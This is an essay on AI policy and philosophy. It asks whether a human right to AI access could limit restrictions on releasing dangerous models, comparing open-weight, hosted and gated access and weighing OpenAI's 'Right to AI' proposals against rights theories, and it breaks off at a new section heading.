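# Whether a human right to AI access can limit restrictions on dangerous AI models

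## What is in dispute

A human right to AI access would entitle every person, whatever their country or income, to use artificial intelligence. Some companies, officials and scholars say that people already have this right, or that governments should create it. The access claim is the view that others owe people access to AI as a matter of right, whatever the basis for that right. Some people oppose certain versions of this claim. They want developers to keep the most capable models from open release, because someone who misused such a model could kill a very large number of people. The chance of harm on that scale is usually called catastrophic risk.

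The disagreement matters in practice when a developer has finished a model with a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could substantially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The developer must then decide who gets the model and in what form.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that offers its models as an online service and as downloads, published rules on December 3, 2026 for deciding when to release a model for download. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek judges the service and the download separately. It compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. If the model trails the strongest existing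 download, DeepSeek can release it under ordinary procedures. If it matches the leading closed models in any of the areas, DeepSeek can offer it as a download only after documenting a sufficient margin of safety. The trade site ChinaTechNews points out in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) that users abroad may therefore have access to DeepSeek's best future models only through the online service.

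Suppose that a model lands in that top tier for biology. Its developer has roughly four options.

### Forms of access

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, retrain the model for their own purposes, and keep using it if the developer closes or changes its mind about offering it. They can also remove its safeguards. The download doesn't include the filters that a company runs on its servers, which is why DeepSeek tests models it may release for download with those filters off.

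Published weights cannot be recalled (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

With hosted access, users send requests to a model that stays on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor, limit or end that use. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some risky topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. These may include a biologist's legitimate questions.

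Gated access is meant for that biologist. It gives vetted users, such as researchers or security teams, more than the public gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model both as Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, and as Mythos, for which organisations must apply. In return, Mythos customers by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. They can also lose the service. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the earlier Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

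Gating can also apply to downloads. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers let credentialed researchers download some high-risk models, much as biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank share data with approved users. Gated downloading is much harder to reverse than gated use of a hosted model, because a single leaked copy would have the same effect as publishing the model.

The last option is not to release the model, though some people usually still use it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate inside both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The developer's staff would then work with systems far stronger than any on sale, and outsiders would have no access to them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

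A developer can begin with hosted access and publish the weights a year later, but it cannot withdraw weights once they are published. This is a reason, though not a decisive one, to start with hosted access when the danger is uncertain. Hosted access is not fully reversible either, because users keep the answers they already have. Delay can also do permanent harm if people would have used the model to find a treatment in time. Safety researchers are alarmed that no company or government can switch off a model stored on a user's own disk, but that is a large part of why users want open weights.

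These options apply to one model at a time, which is easy to forget in general arguments about "open" and "closed" AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the usual debate confuses how capable a system is with who should have access to it, and proposes tiers of access based on a system's capability, autonomy, safety and field of use. DeepSeek's comparison with existing downloads also focuses on the individual model. It approximates a test of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. A weak model adds little risk if a stronger one is already on the internet.

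### Who restricts, and who is restricted

Talk of "restricting access to AI" can refer to three acts, and a right might bear on each of them differently.

A developer may withhold a model's weights, as DeepSeek would if a top-tier model lacked the required margin of safety. A company does not ordinarily violate anyone's rights by declining to give away something it has made, so a critic has to show that DeepSeek had a duty to publish the weights and owed that duty to users.

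A state may forbid developers to release a model. In September 2026 Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that US Senate negotiators hoped would give the government that power. Such a law could stop a willing developer from publishing and an eager user from downloading, and the two would have different complaints. The developer would complain about its own freedom to publish. American lawyers argue that complaint under the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech at all. Even if they are, it does not follow that users have a right to receive them from a developer who would rather keep them. The timing of a ban also matters, because developers lose control of weights once they are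 public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after that point, but only at the right chokepoints.

A state may also compel access. A legislature could order a company to serve customers it would prefer to refuse, to cap its prices, or to publish its weights. Here the developer is the one under restraint, and if it withheld the model out of fear of misuse, the state would be overriding its judgement of the danger. (A government that pays for a public AI service out of taxes could widen access without forcing any developer to do anything.)

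### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

Whether any of these acts wrongs someone depends on what kind of right that person has. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four meanings of the word "right", and most philosophers accept his analysis. This account follows the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* (2005).

- A claim is a right that someone else has a duty to honour. Employees have a claim to their wages because the employer owes them those wages. If the access claim is literally a claim, then for each person who lacks AI there is somebody who owes it to them.
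- A liberty, which the entry calls a privilege, is the absence of a duty. You have a liberty to pick up a shell on the beach because you have no duty to leave it there. A person who runs a downloaded model at home, in a country with no law against it, exercises a liberty.
- A power is the ability to change what people may, must or must not do. A legislature that makes publishing certain weights a crime uses a power. So does a developer that attaches a permissive licence to its weights, since it gives strangers permissions that they lacked before.
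- An immunity is protection against someone else's power. If a constitution stops the legislature from banning the publication of weights, developers have an immunity, and the ban has no legal effect.

A liberty to use AI, as in "everyone should be free to use AI," is easily confused with a claim to access, which would oblige someone to provide it. A liberty to gather shells, for example, puts nobody under a duty to supply them. If people have only a liberty to use AI, a developer does not wrong anyone by withholding its weights.

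Users who object to a state ban need only a negative right, which is a right to be left alone by the government. Users who object to a developer's refusal, or who insist that the state compel access, need a positive right, which entitles them to have a good or service provided. Positive rights are controversial. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected that, without institutions, no identifiable person has to fulfil a supposed right to health care, so it creates no definite duty. *Rights* also gives a standard reply in defense of positive rights in general, that the moral case for meeting a person's medical needs may be just as strong as the case for protecting that person from assault. O'Neill's objection is awkward for AI because the duty to provide access might fall on the company with the best model, every company with an adequate one, or the user's own government, and these answers lead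 to very different policies.

### Moral rights and treaty rights

The claim that access to AI is a human right may be moral or legal. Moral human rights rest on moral reasons, and people would have them even if no government recognised them. Treaty rights exist because states agreed to a text, which chiefly binds the states that accepted it. A moral right to AI could therefore exist even if no treaty mentions AI, but even a good moral argument for it would not give anyone a case to bring before a court. A company's promise to keep publishing its models is neither kind of right. It may create expectations, but the company can usually change its policy.

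Legal and moral rights can also conflict. A developer in a country without AI legislation may have a legal liberty to publish the weights of a dangerous model but a moral duty not to. Similarly, a ban could be lawful and still wrong the people it deprives of access.

Philosophers also disagree about what a moral right does for the person who has it. According to the interest theory, rights serve their holders' interests. In Joseph Raz's influential version, a person has a right when, other things being equal, some part of their well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. According to the rival will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, including the ability to waive it, and so makes the holder what H. L. A. Hart called "a small scale sovereign." The will theory explains promises and property well, but it has trouble with infants, who cannot exercise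 control and yet surely have a right not to be tortured. The interest theory can accommodate infants. Its difficulty is that people often have a strong interest in something without having a right to it, as you do in your spouse's winning lottery ticket. Most arguments for a right to AI appeal to people's interests in learning, working or staying healthy, so the interest theory is the natural one to test them against. Raz traced journalists' right to protect their sources to the public's interest in independent media, and Frances Kamm answered that in that case the journalist's own interest is not sufficient for the duty. Similarly, arguments for open weights often appeal to public benefits such as faster research and better cyberdefence, which may be good reasons to publish a model without giving any individual a right to it.

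### What "constrain" could mean

If people have some right to AI access, that right could limit restrictions on dangerous models in four different ways.

- The right could veto the restriction. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat ordinary social aims such as national wealth. A veto over safety restrictions needs more than that, because the people whom a misused model might kill have rights of their own, and one trump can beat another. Alan Gewirth argued that at least one right is absolute, the right not to be made the victim of a homicidal project. Some philosophers would allow exceptions even to this one if that were the only way to prevent a great many deaths. A right to download software would have to be stronger still.
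- The right could raise the justification that a restriction needs. Philosophers call a right that always counts, but that other considerations can outweigh, a pro tanto right. A government facing such a right could not ban a model for the sake of a domestic company's profits, or choose a total ban where a narrower measure would protect people equally well. Courts often put this into practice through a proportionality test: the limit must serve a legitimate aim, be suited and necessary to that aim, and not cost too much for what it gains.
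- The right could shift the burden of proof. This settles who loses when the evidence is missing, which is a separate matter from how much justification a restriction needs. Imagine that evaluators cannot tell whether a model would help a novice to make a pathogen. If the burden lies on whoever wants to restrict, the weights go out. Under DeepSeek's rule for its top tier they stay in, because the company must first document that release is safe. Özcan and colleagues likewise want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. An access right of this kind would reverse that presumption, and the effect could be large wherever tests are inconclusive.
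- The right could leave the restriction standing and create a debt to those who lose access. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished violating a right, which is wrong, from infringing it permissibly. If a starving man eats the pie on your windowsill, he may have acted rightly and still owe you an apology, and compensation if he can manage it. By the same reasoning a state could be right to block a model and still owe something to the researchers who had a good use for it, perhaps gated access or a safer substitute.

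Philosophers known as specificationists do not accept that such debts exist. They hold that a right, once fully spelled out, already contains its exceptions. They would say that people have a right to AI except where access would endanger many lives, so a justified ban takes away nothing anyone was entitled to. Thomson objects that this view does not explain the apology for the pie. The view also makes the right useless in an argument about whether to release a model, because nobody could say what the right covers until they had settled that argument on other grounds.

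## What people mean by a right to AI

People who call for a right to AI want different things. Most want everyone to have an affordable AI service. Others want the public to help decide how companies build and release AI, which could lead to more restrictions.

### A basic level of service

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued since August 2025 that everyone has a "Right to AI." In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, its head of policy, Chris Lehane (2025), compared AI to electricity and clean water, and wrote that a lack of money should not exclude anyone from modern life. He wanted everyone to have useful AI tools free of charge, but added that this did not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems."

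OpenAI mediates access to the models it hosts, but people who download a model's weights have "unmediated" access. Lehane's exception therefore rules out a right to the weights of the strongest models. It does not rule out hosted access to those models, or open weights for weaker ones. OpenAI had released open-weight models three weeks earlier and, in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), presented the release as a way to put AI in as many people's hands as possible.

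Most of the duties in Lehane's proposal fall on governments. He wants them to teach people to use AI, adopt it in public agencies, open up government data, speed up planning for power plants and data centres, and make sure users can switch providers and take their data with them. OpenAI's contribution is its free tier, which it could end whenever it liked. So if this right is a claim in Hohfeld's sense, people hold it against the state, not OpenAI.

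Lehane also calls the right to AI "inseparable from the right to safe and trustworthy AI." On that view, the right never covered unsafe systems. This is close to the specificationist position and is equally unhelpful in deciding whether to release a model. Lehane also wants the right to cover AI that keeps improving, so the minimum would rise with the technology. A capability that only frontier models have today could be part of everyone's free minimum in two years. If that capability is dangerous, safeguards would have to improve just as fast.

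OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 in a 13-page paper of policy proposals, which also included a public wealth fund and a shorter working week. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the OpenAI page that introduces the paper, calls the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory," so they commit the company to very little. The passage on the right to AI, quoted in the essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, compares access to AI to literacy campaigns and to bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. The newsletter Rift Dispatch quotes more of the passage, including a list of groups that society should not leave out, namely workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities. A library or a small business can't have a human right in the ordinary sense, although its readers or workers can, so this part of the proposal is economic policy.

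Elsewhere, the paper accepts that "some systems may need to be controlled for safety," and holds that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models," according to extracts in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. People would instead need AI that is useful, affordable and private. If that is correct, a government could forbid the release of a top-tier model without infringing the right.

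By September, OpenAI was asking governments for more. *The Participation Economy* (2026), which it wrote for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, urges governments to treat access to advanced AI as "economic infrastructure." It says startups, researchers and schools should be able to get capable models and enough computing time to run them, and everyone should have access to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. It also warns that AI could deepen the advantages of the largest institutions if only they can afford the most capable agents. This is in tension with the April paper, which played down the need for the strongest models. One way to reconcile the two is to say that people should not be excluded from a model because of high prices, but may be excluded because it is dangerous.

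The September paper also contains evidence that access alone does less than one might expect. OpenAI compared the 10% of its business customers that use AI most with customers in the middle. In June 2026 the heavy users got 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as the middle group, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes the gap to staff training, tools and redesigned work as well as access to models. Someone who wants a right to AI to gain economic opportunity therefore has more reason to demand training than model weights.

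The columnist Lamentillo asks for a similar minimum but defends it differently. In the Manila Bulletin's *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), Lamentillo argues that people need some practical means of exercising their rights to education, work, information and expression, and that AI is becoming that means. For instance, a student in a district without a chemistry teacher can learn from an AI tutor, and a farmer can ask about a pest in her own language. This is a linkage argument, which derives a right to AI from other rights that people can't adequately enjoy without it. Governments would meet the duty through public investment, with AI services in libraries, schools and clinics. Lamentillo says the right doesn't mean "unregulated, unlimited use."

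Lamentillo also argues for access on grounds of fairness, because banks, employers and governments increasingly use AI to make decisions about people, who need AI of their own to check and contest those decisions. This gives users some reason to want a model that no bank or agency controls, and perhaps one that runs on their own computer. But an ordinary model is enough to contest a loan refusal, so the argument supports open weights for ordinary models, not for one that could help someone make a pathogen.

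### From privilege to right

Lehane's comparison with electricity raises the question of when people gain a right to a useful technology. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) offer a test in *Access to Generative AI*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. They write that access to a new technology often starts as a privilege (in the sense of a luxury, not Hohfeld's liberty) and becomes a right "once lack of access starts preventing meaningful societal participation." They ask whether generative AI is on the same path.

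The test fits some familiar cases. If a town accepts housing applications only online, a person without the internet can't apply. By the same test, a right to AI could exist in one country but not another, or in 2030 but not today. The test also supports a right to ordinary models more strongly than a right to the newest ones, because a technology usually becomes indispensable only after it has become cheap and common, which a model released last week is not. Competition complicates this, because a freelancer may be unable to find work once rivals have a much better model. Even then, the freelancer only needs to use the model, not own a copy.

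The test has two weaknesses. First, societies came to treat electricity as a necessity, but it takes a further moral argument to show that they owe it to everyone. Second, sellers can help to bring the condition about. Lehane wants local, state and federal agencies to move their services to AI, and each agency that does so makes life harder for people without it.

At least two of the essay's three authors have worked for OpenAI. Ziad Reslan was a member of the company's product policy staff and a senior fellow at Yale in January 2026, according to *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast episode (Frazier and Reslan, 2026). *Kim Malfacini*, a profile in the business directory The Org, lists product policy at OpenAI as Malfacini's most recent job. The essay may well be right, but it shouldn't count as independent support for the company's view.

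### Does it matter that a seller makes the argument?

Critics of the April paper focused on OpenAI's interest in its own proposals. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects that the company wants governments to treat its product as a public necessity and subsidise it. The essay contrasts this with New Deal rural electrification, when the US government put up power lines in areas private utilities had neglected, rather than giving people credits to spend at those utilities. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that the passage on the right to AI is followed directly by a call for more energy infrastructure, which OpenAI needs for its data centres.

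Salvaggio also contrasts the paper with OpenAI's actions. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced models, would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. But the bill contained much besides the cluster, and Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a single state regulating frontier AI, which weakens the evidence of hypocrisy.

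OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* recommends stronger controls on certain models alongside "a vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems." In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, thinks this arrangement conveniently leaves the frontier to OpenAI. This is the criticism most directly relevant to model weights. According to Rift Dispatch, a company that really believed in a right to AI would campaign for public computing, open weights, free access for education and antitrust rules.

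These critics give good reasons to think that OpenAI would profit if people believed in a right to AI, but that doesn't disprove the right. A drug company that makes money from insulin can still be correct that diabetics have a right to it. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, drew the same distinction in Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. She called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate, but said this was a reason to make sure that others carried the conversation further, not to dismiss its paper. Companies also have interests on both sides. A developer that builds its business around open models would gain from a right to weights, and one that sells hosted access gains when a government bans downloads of its rivals' models. Rejecting arguments because of motive would therefore rule out the industry's arguments both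 for and against open weights.

A company's motives matter when outsiders have to take its word. OpenAI knows more than outsiders do about whether a model is too dangerous to publish, and it makes money if the model is judged too dangerous. It also has an incentive to describe its free tier as good enough to count as the minimum level of access. Outside testing is the remedy for both problems.

The objection about subsidies holds whatever OpenAI's motives are. Even if everyone has a right to basic AI, a government could honour it by running a public service or paying libraries to host an open-weight model, without buying anything from OpenAI. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* that Congress should guarantee access. He rejects a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,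 to distribute the benefits of advanced AI by auction, because an auction guarantees nothing to people who are outbid.

### A share of what the public made

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) object to treating AI purely as a commercial product. Their argument begins with an expected shortage of electricity, network capacity and computing power, which they think will lead AI companies to cut back on free access.

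If 1.47 billion smartphones had AI features and the apps on each phone sent 60 requests a second at the busiest moments, together they would send about 88 billion requests a second. This figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, since it assumes that every phone hits its peak at once. But demand could exceed supply at much lower numbers too. When it does, providers can ration access by price, subscription tier, region or institution, and the people with the least money tend to lose out.

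Crowcroft and colleagues give two main reasons why people should not lose out in this way. First, companies train their models mostly on knowledge that the public produced, such as books, research and websites. Patents and copyrights expire, after which anyone may use the work, and public libraries lend books to rich and poor alike. By analogy, AI built from shared knowledge should be available on similar terms. The second reason is equal opportunity. People who can pay for a premium model in effect borrow skills that others spent years acquiring, while those who can't pay fall behind at school and at work.

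Even if the public contributed to a model, the argument from public knowledge doesn't show that companies owe the public free use of it. They might owe a share of the profits, or nothing, just as an engineer who learned from library books may charge clients the full rate. The comparison with copyright also suggests a delay, since protection lasts for decades before a work becomes free to all. An advocate of open weights could use it to argue that companies should publish their old models, but it gives little support to publishing a new one on the day it is finished. The argument from equal opportunity avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. It supports letting people use good models, which companies can do through hosted access without publishing the weights.

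The proposed right is "intergenerational" because it also protects people not yet born, whose living conditions today's energy use could damage. The law would therefore limit energy use as well as guarantee access. It could require providers to share out AI by a rule such as max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible before anyone else gets more. To save energy, the researchers want to split AI systems into parts, so that simple steps run close to the user and only the hardest reasoning runs in large data centres.

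Crowcroft and colleagues describe a right to AI *outputs*, which is hard to apply to open weights. Copying a model takes hardly any energy, but running it takes more, and no regulator could meter or cap the use of millions of private copies. They also accept that the interests of future people can limit how much AI someone may use today. If so, it is hard to see why the risk of mass death could not limit which models people may download.

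### A say in how AI develops

In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) use the same phrase for a different kind of right. They argue that individuals and communities affected by AI are entitled to "shape, critique, and govern" it. They model this on the "right to the city," the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents should shape their city together rather than leave it to planners and markets.

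Mushkani and colleagues call this a "power right" because the public would gain a power, in Hohfeld's sense, over developers. People would exercise it through local AI councils, public audits and data cooperatives. The group gives four grounds for the right. Democracies should give people a say in decisions that affect them. Models often misrepresent minorities, who need a way to correct this. If a few companies control AI, they could narrow what everyone else reads and believes. Finally, the public produces the data that AI relies on.

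Mushkani and colleagues also adapt a "ladder" that the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to separate real influence from token consultation. On the lowest of their four tiers, the "Minimal Right to AI," people use AI services and at most fill in a feedback form. The free service that Lehane proposes would belong on this tier, and even unlimited free access to ChatGPT would provide little of what Mushkani and colleagues want.

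This right could support restrictions on open weights as easily as it could oppose them. The public would help set constraints and decide which risks are acceptable, and it might decide that a certain model is too dangerous to publish. Mushkani and colleagues lean somewhat towards openness because they think wider access to models trained on public data could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. But the right they propose would leave the decision to the people affected, so it would not guarantee access to the weights for any individual who wanted them.

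Deciding who should get a vote is hard. If a misused model could start a pandemic, its release affects people all over the world, including those who never use AI. A local council that voted to publish the weights would risk the lives of people who had no say. Local participation works better for a city's own use of AI, such as software that screens welfare claims. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that participation can become merely symbolic and that high-stakes fields may need technical oversight as well.

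### The proposals compared

Five of the seven proposals below ask for some level of service, ranging from free basic tools to AI agents. Mushkani and colleagues ask for a share of control, and the Lawfare essay supplies a test for when access becomes a right. None of the seven makes downloadable weights the thing that people have a right to. (American right-to-compute laws and free-speech arguments come closer, but they mainly protect people from interference by the state.)

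| Proposal | Who holds the right | What they would get | Who has the duty | Ground | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, August 2025 | Everyone | Free, useful and safe AI tools | Mainly governments | Taking part in modern life | No right to those of the strongest models |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Workers, small businesses, schools, libraries, underserved communities | Affordable AI and training | Mainly governments | Taking part in the economy | Not required; some systems may need controls |
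| OpenAI, September 2026 | Every person, small firms, public institutions | Agents, capable models, enough inference | Mainly governments | Economic opportunity | Not required |
| Manila Bulletin (Lamentillo) | Every person | A minimum of affordable, private, safe AI | Governments and public institutions | Other human rights; contesting automated decisions | Not required |
| Reslan, Malfacini and Chen | People who can't take part in society without AI | Access to generative AI | The test leaves this open | Taking part in society | Only if people can't take part without them |
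| Crowcroft and colleagues | Citizens now and in future | A fair share of AI outputs | Lawmakers, and providers under their rules | Public knowledge; equal opportunity | Not required; hard to combine with energy limits |
| Mushkani and colleagues | Individuals and communities that AI affects | A say in governing AI | Developers and governments | Democracy, justice, independent thought, public data | The public could allow or forbid them |

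## Whether AI access is a right grounded in people's interests

Something can be good for people without their having a right to it. In Raz's version of the interest theory, people have a right to something only if their interest in it is important enough to put someone under a duty to supply it. Reglitz (2024), in *Human Rights as Protections of a Minimally Decent Human Life*, gives the example of the newest iPhone, which many people would like but which doesn't meet this test. Anyone who defends a right to AI this way has to show that people's interest in it is important enough to create such a duty.

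The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015), breaks that step into parts. With AI access filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. For everyone alive today, simply as a human being, access to AI serves one or more basic interests, such as health, understanding, autonomy or achievement.
2. In each person's case, this interest is important enough, other things being equal, to justify putting others under a duty to protect or provide access.
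3. Others can feasibly carry out that duty, given how people and societies generally work, and it does not burden them too heavily.
4. So everyone alive today has a right to AI access.

The words "alive today" rule out the objection that medieval peasants can't have had a right to AI. Tasioulas thinks people may now have a human right to help with having children, including IVF, although nobody had that right before IVF became feasible.

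Premises 2 and 3 are thresholds, and an interest has to pass both. The importance threshold (premise 2) depends only on the interests of the person who would hold the right. An interest can matter a great deal to that person and still fail it. Few things matter more to people than romantic love, but nobody has a duty to love you, and love given out of duty would not be worth much. Everyone else's interests count at the burden threshold (premise 3). Tasioulas's example is a right to the highest attainable standard of health care. Everyone has a strong interest in such care, but the duty to provide it would probably impose too great a burden, partly at the expense of other human rights, so people have a right to a more modest standard.

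The argument works only if "access" means the same thing in all four lines. A reader could easily defend premise 1 with a free chatbot in mind and then read the conclusion as covering downloadable weights. The argument has to be assessed separately for each form of access.

### What people want AI for

The best starting point for defending the right is everyone's interest in learning. Lamentillo, in the Manila Bulletin, describes AI as a "universal language machine" that can teach and translate across barriers of literacy, disability and geography. Learning is also mostly not a positional good, meaning one that is valuable because other people lack it. For example, what you learn about photosynthesis is worth no less when your neighbour learns it too.

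But learning rarely requires a frontier model. A student working through school chemistry gains little from a tutor that can also design proteins. A research biologist might gain a lot, but the biologist's claim to such a model comes from their work, and a human right has to belong to people simply as human beings. Tasioulas allows that people can have further rights as members of a particular society or parties to a particular relationship. A biologist's claim to a specialised model would be more like one of these, and gated access would be a good way to meet it.

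AI can also get in the way of achievement, one of the interests on Tasioulas's list. He defines it as doing difficult things in a way that merits admiration, so someone whose model wrote their novel has not achieved much. This doesn't count against a right to use AI, because people can choose not to use it. But it makes "AI lets people do more" weaker evidence for premise 1 than it sounds.

Everyone also has an interest in earning a living and having a say in public life. Part of this interest doesn't depend on what others have. If AI helps you understand a benefits form, it helps you just as much when everyone else has it too. Competition for jobs is different, because each applicant wants an advantage over the others. A right to such an advantage fails at the importance threshold, since Tasioulas excludes rights that cannot be secured for everyone at once, and not everyone can be ahead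 of everyone else.

Everyone can be protected against being left behind. This may require access to quite good models, if employers come to expect applicants to use them. But a government can provide this protection either by giving everyone a model or by keeping it from everyone. If neither applicants nor employers may use a dangerous new model, no applicant falls behind another for lack of it. People could still complain of being left behind if a developer withheld a model from the public but let its own staff keep using it, an arrangement that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly debated. Even then, it would be as reasonable for outsiders to ask for limits on the company's own use as to ask for the model's weights.

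Mushkani and colleagues have a different worry, that as a few companies and governments make more of the decisions about AI, everyone else will become "passive recipients" of systems that shape their lives. Reglitz makes a related point about political freedom, that people under a benevolent dictator may be content but still lack something important, because their well-being depends on the ruler's whim. Someone who relies on a hosted assistant for work, study and medical questions is in a milder version of that position, since the provider can change the assistant or close the account.

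Everyone has an interest in not living at another's mercy. This interest supports access to strong models better than the interest in learning does, because a weak model may be little protection against an organisation that has a strong one. The same interest also supports open weights, since a provider cannot take back a copy on your own computer. This is probably the best interest-based argument for publishing the weights of frontier models.

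The argument that people need copies of model weights to avoid domination has two weaknesses. First, a copy doesn't give a person with a laptop the same power as a company with a data centre. People usually control dangerous concentrations of power through courts, regulators and elections. Citizens don't rely on owning tanks to keep the army in check, for example. Second, if a model can help someone start a pandemic, publishing it puts everyone at the mercy of any stranger who downloads it. Someone who fears domination therefore has reason to want strict oversight of whoever holds the model, and has little to gain from a copy.

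### Whether AI reshapes basic capabilities

Alessandra Buccella argues more broadly, in *AI and Social Justice* on the Blog of the APA, that justice requires access to AI for everyone. Her argument relies on the capability approach, a theory of justice whose best-known advocates are Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. The theory holds that a just society puts all its members in a position to do and be certain basic things, such as staying healthy and living a life of normal length. Access to AI matters, in her view, because AI now partly determines what it takes to have these capabilities.

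Buccella offers examples as illustrations rather than proof, and most of them support a right to services that use AI rather than a right to access AI directly. Rescue services use machine learning to coordinate evacuations, hospitals use it to manage transplant waiting lists, and some surgeons work with high-precision robots. The evacuees and patients benefit without using an AI system themselves. Patients may have a right to good hospitals, and good hospitals may need AI, but it doesn't follow that patients have a right to access a model.

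In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They treat how to provide those benefits as a separate question, and expect the means to be a mixture of free services, state provision, released models and international action. Withholding one model could therefore be compatible with a right to benefit, provided that people received the benefits in some other way.

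Buccella has two modest kinds of access in mind, and neither requires a frontier model. "Practical access" means at least a computer, fast internet and basic software. "Intellectual access" means an education in how AI works, how it affects society and where it fails. Buccella also insists that people must be free to do without AI, because the capability approach aims to give people options without forcing anyone to use them. Groups harmed by biased algorithms should be able to appeal decisions that officials make with AI, or veto its use altogether. So if AI reshapes basic capabilities, people may need protection from it as well as access to it.

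### Whether these interests are important enough

Several philosophers have proposed standards for how important an interest must be to support a human right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, James Griffin argues that human rights protect "normative agency," the ability to form and pursue your own idea of a worthwhile life. Normative agency requires autonomy, liberty and a minimum of education, information and resources. AI could supply part of that minimum to a child without a teacher or library.

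For Griffin, though, agency has a threshold, and people far above it have no more rights than people just above it. A software engineer who wants a better coding assistant is already far above it. Griffin also thinks that rights should have simple boundaries and a small safety margin, which would justify somewhat more access than people strictly need, but not enough to get from a basic tutor to a model at the frontier of biology.

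Griffin's account is more useful to someone who objects to a ban. He holds that liberty means others may not forcibly stop you from pursuing what you see as a worthwhile life. A programmer who has spent years adapting open models could fairly complain if the state banned all of them. The complaint would be much weaker if the state banned only a few dangerous models and left hundreds of others to work on.

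James Nickel sets the standard for human rights at the conditions of "a minimally good life," which many philosophers call a minimally decent life. Reglitz uses the same standard to defend a human right to free internet access. AI access doesn't yet meet it in most cases, since many people live decent lives without using a chatbot. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. They think people could need AI to secure their human rights in some situations, such as when it is used to predict extreme weather, but that AI is not yet important or pervasive enough for claims to it on this basis to be common.

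They expect this could change. The standard for a decent life rises with technology, so if AI makes much better health care and schooling cheap, people may come to have a right to the better versions. AI might also be the best feasible way to help people whose governments are failing them, even if it isn't the only way. Mobile phones similarly improved incomes, education and public health in many poor countries without institutions having to reform first. Still, about two billion people have no internet access, and a right to AI couldn't help them until they are connected.

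Tasioulas thinks that Nickel's standard is less helpful than it appears, because nobody can say what a minimally good life includes without first deciding what people owe one another. Nobody can say, for example, whether it includes university or only primary school. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether others have a duty to provide AI will probably also disagree about whether a minimally good life in 2026 requires it, and they can't settle the matter by appealing to Nickel's standard.

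Both standards limit how much the right can require. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe claims from human rights as "capped" because they end once people's basic needs are met. If an ordinary model meets the need, the right is satisfied, and the existence of a better model doesn't create a new claim. For anything beyond the cap, they rely on other moral reasons, including beneficence and the unfairness of being born in a poor country. Those reasons may be strong, but they don't depend on anyone's human rights being unmet.

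### Who would have the duty

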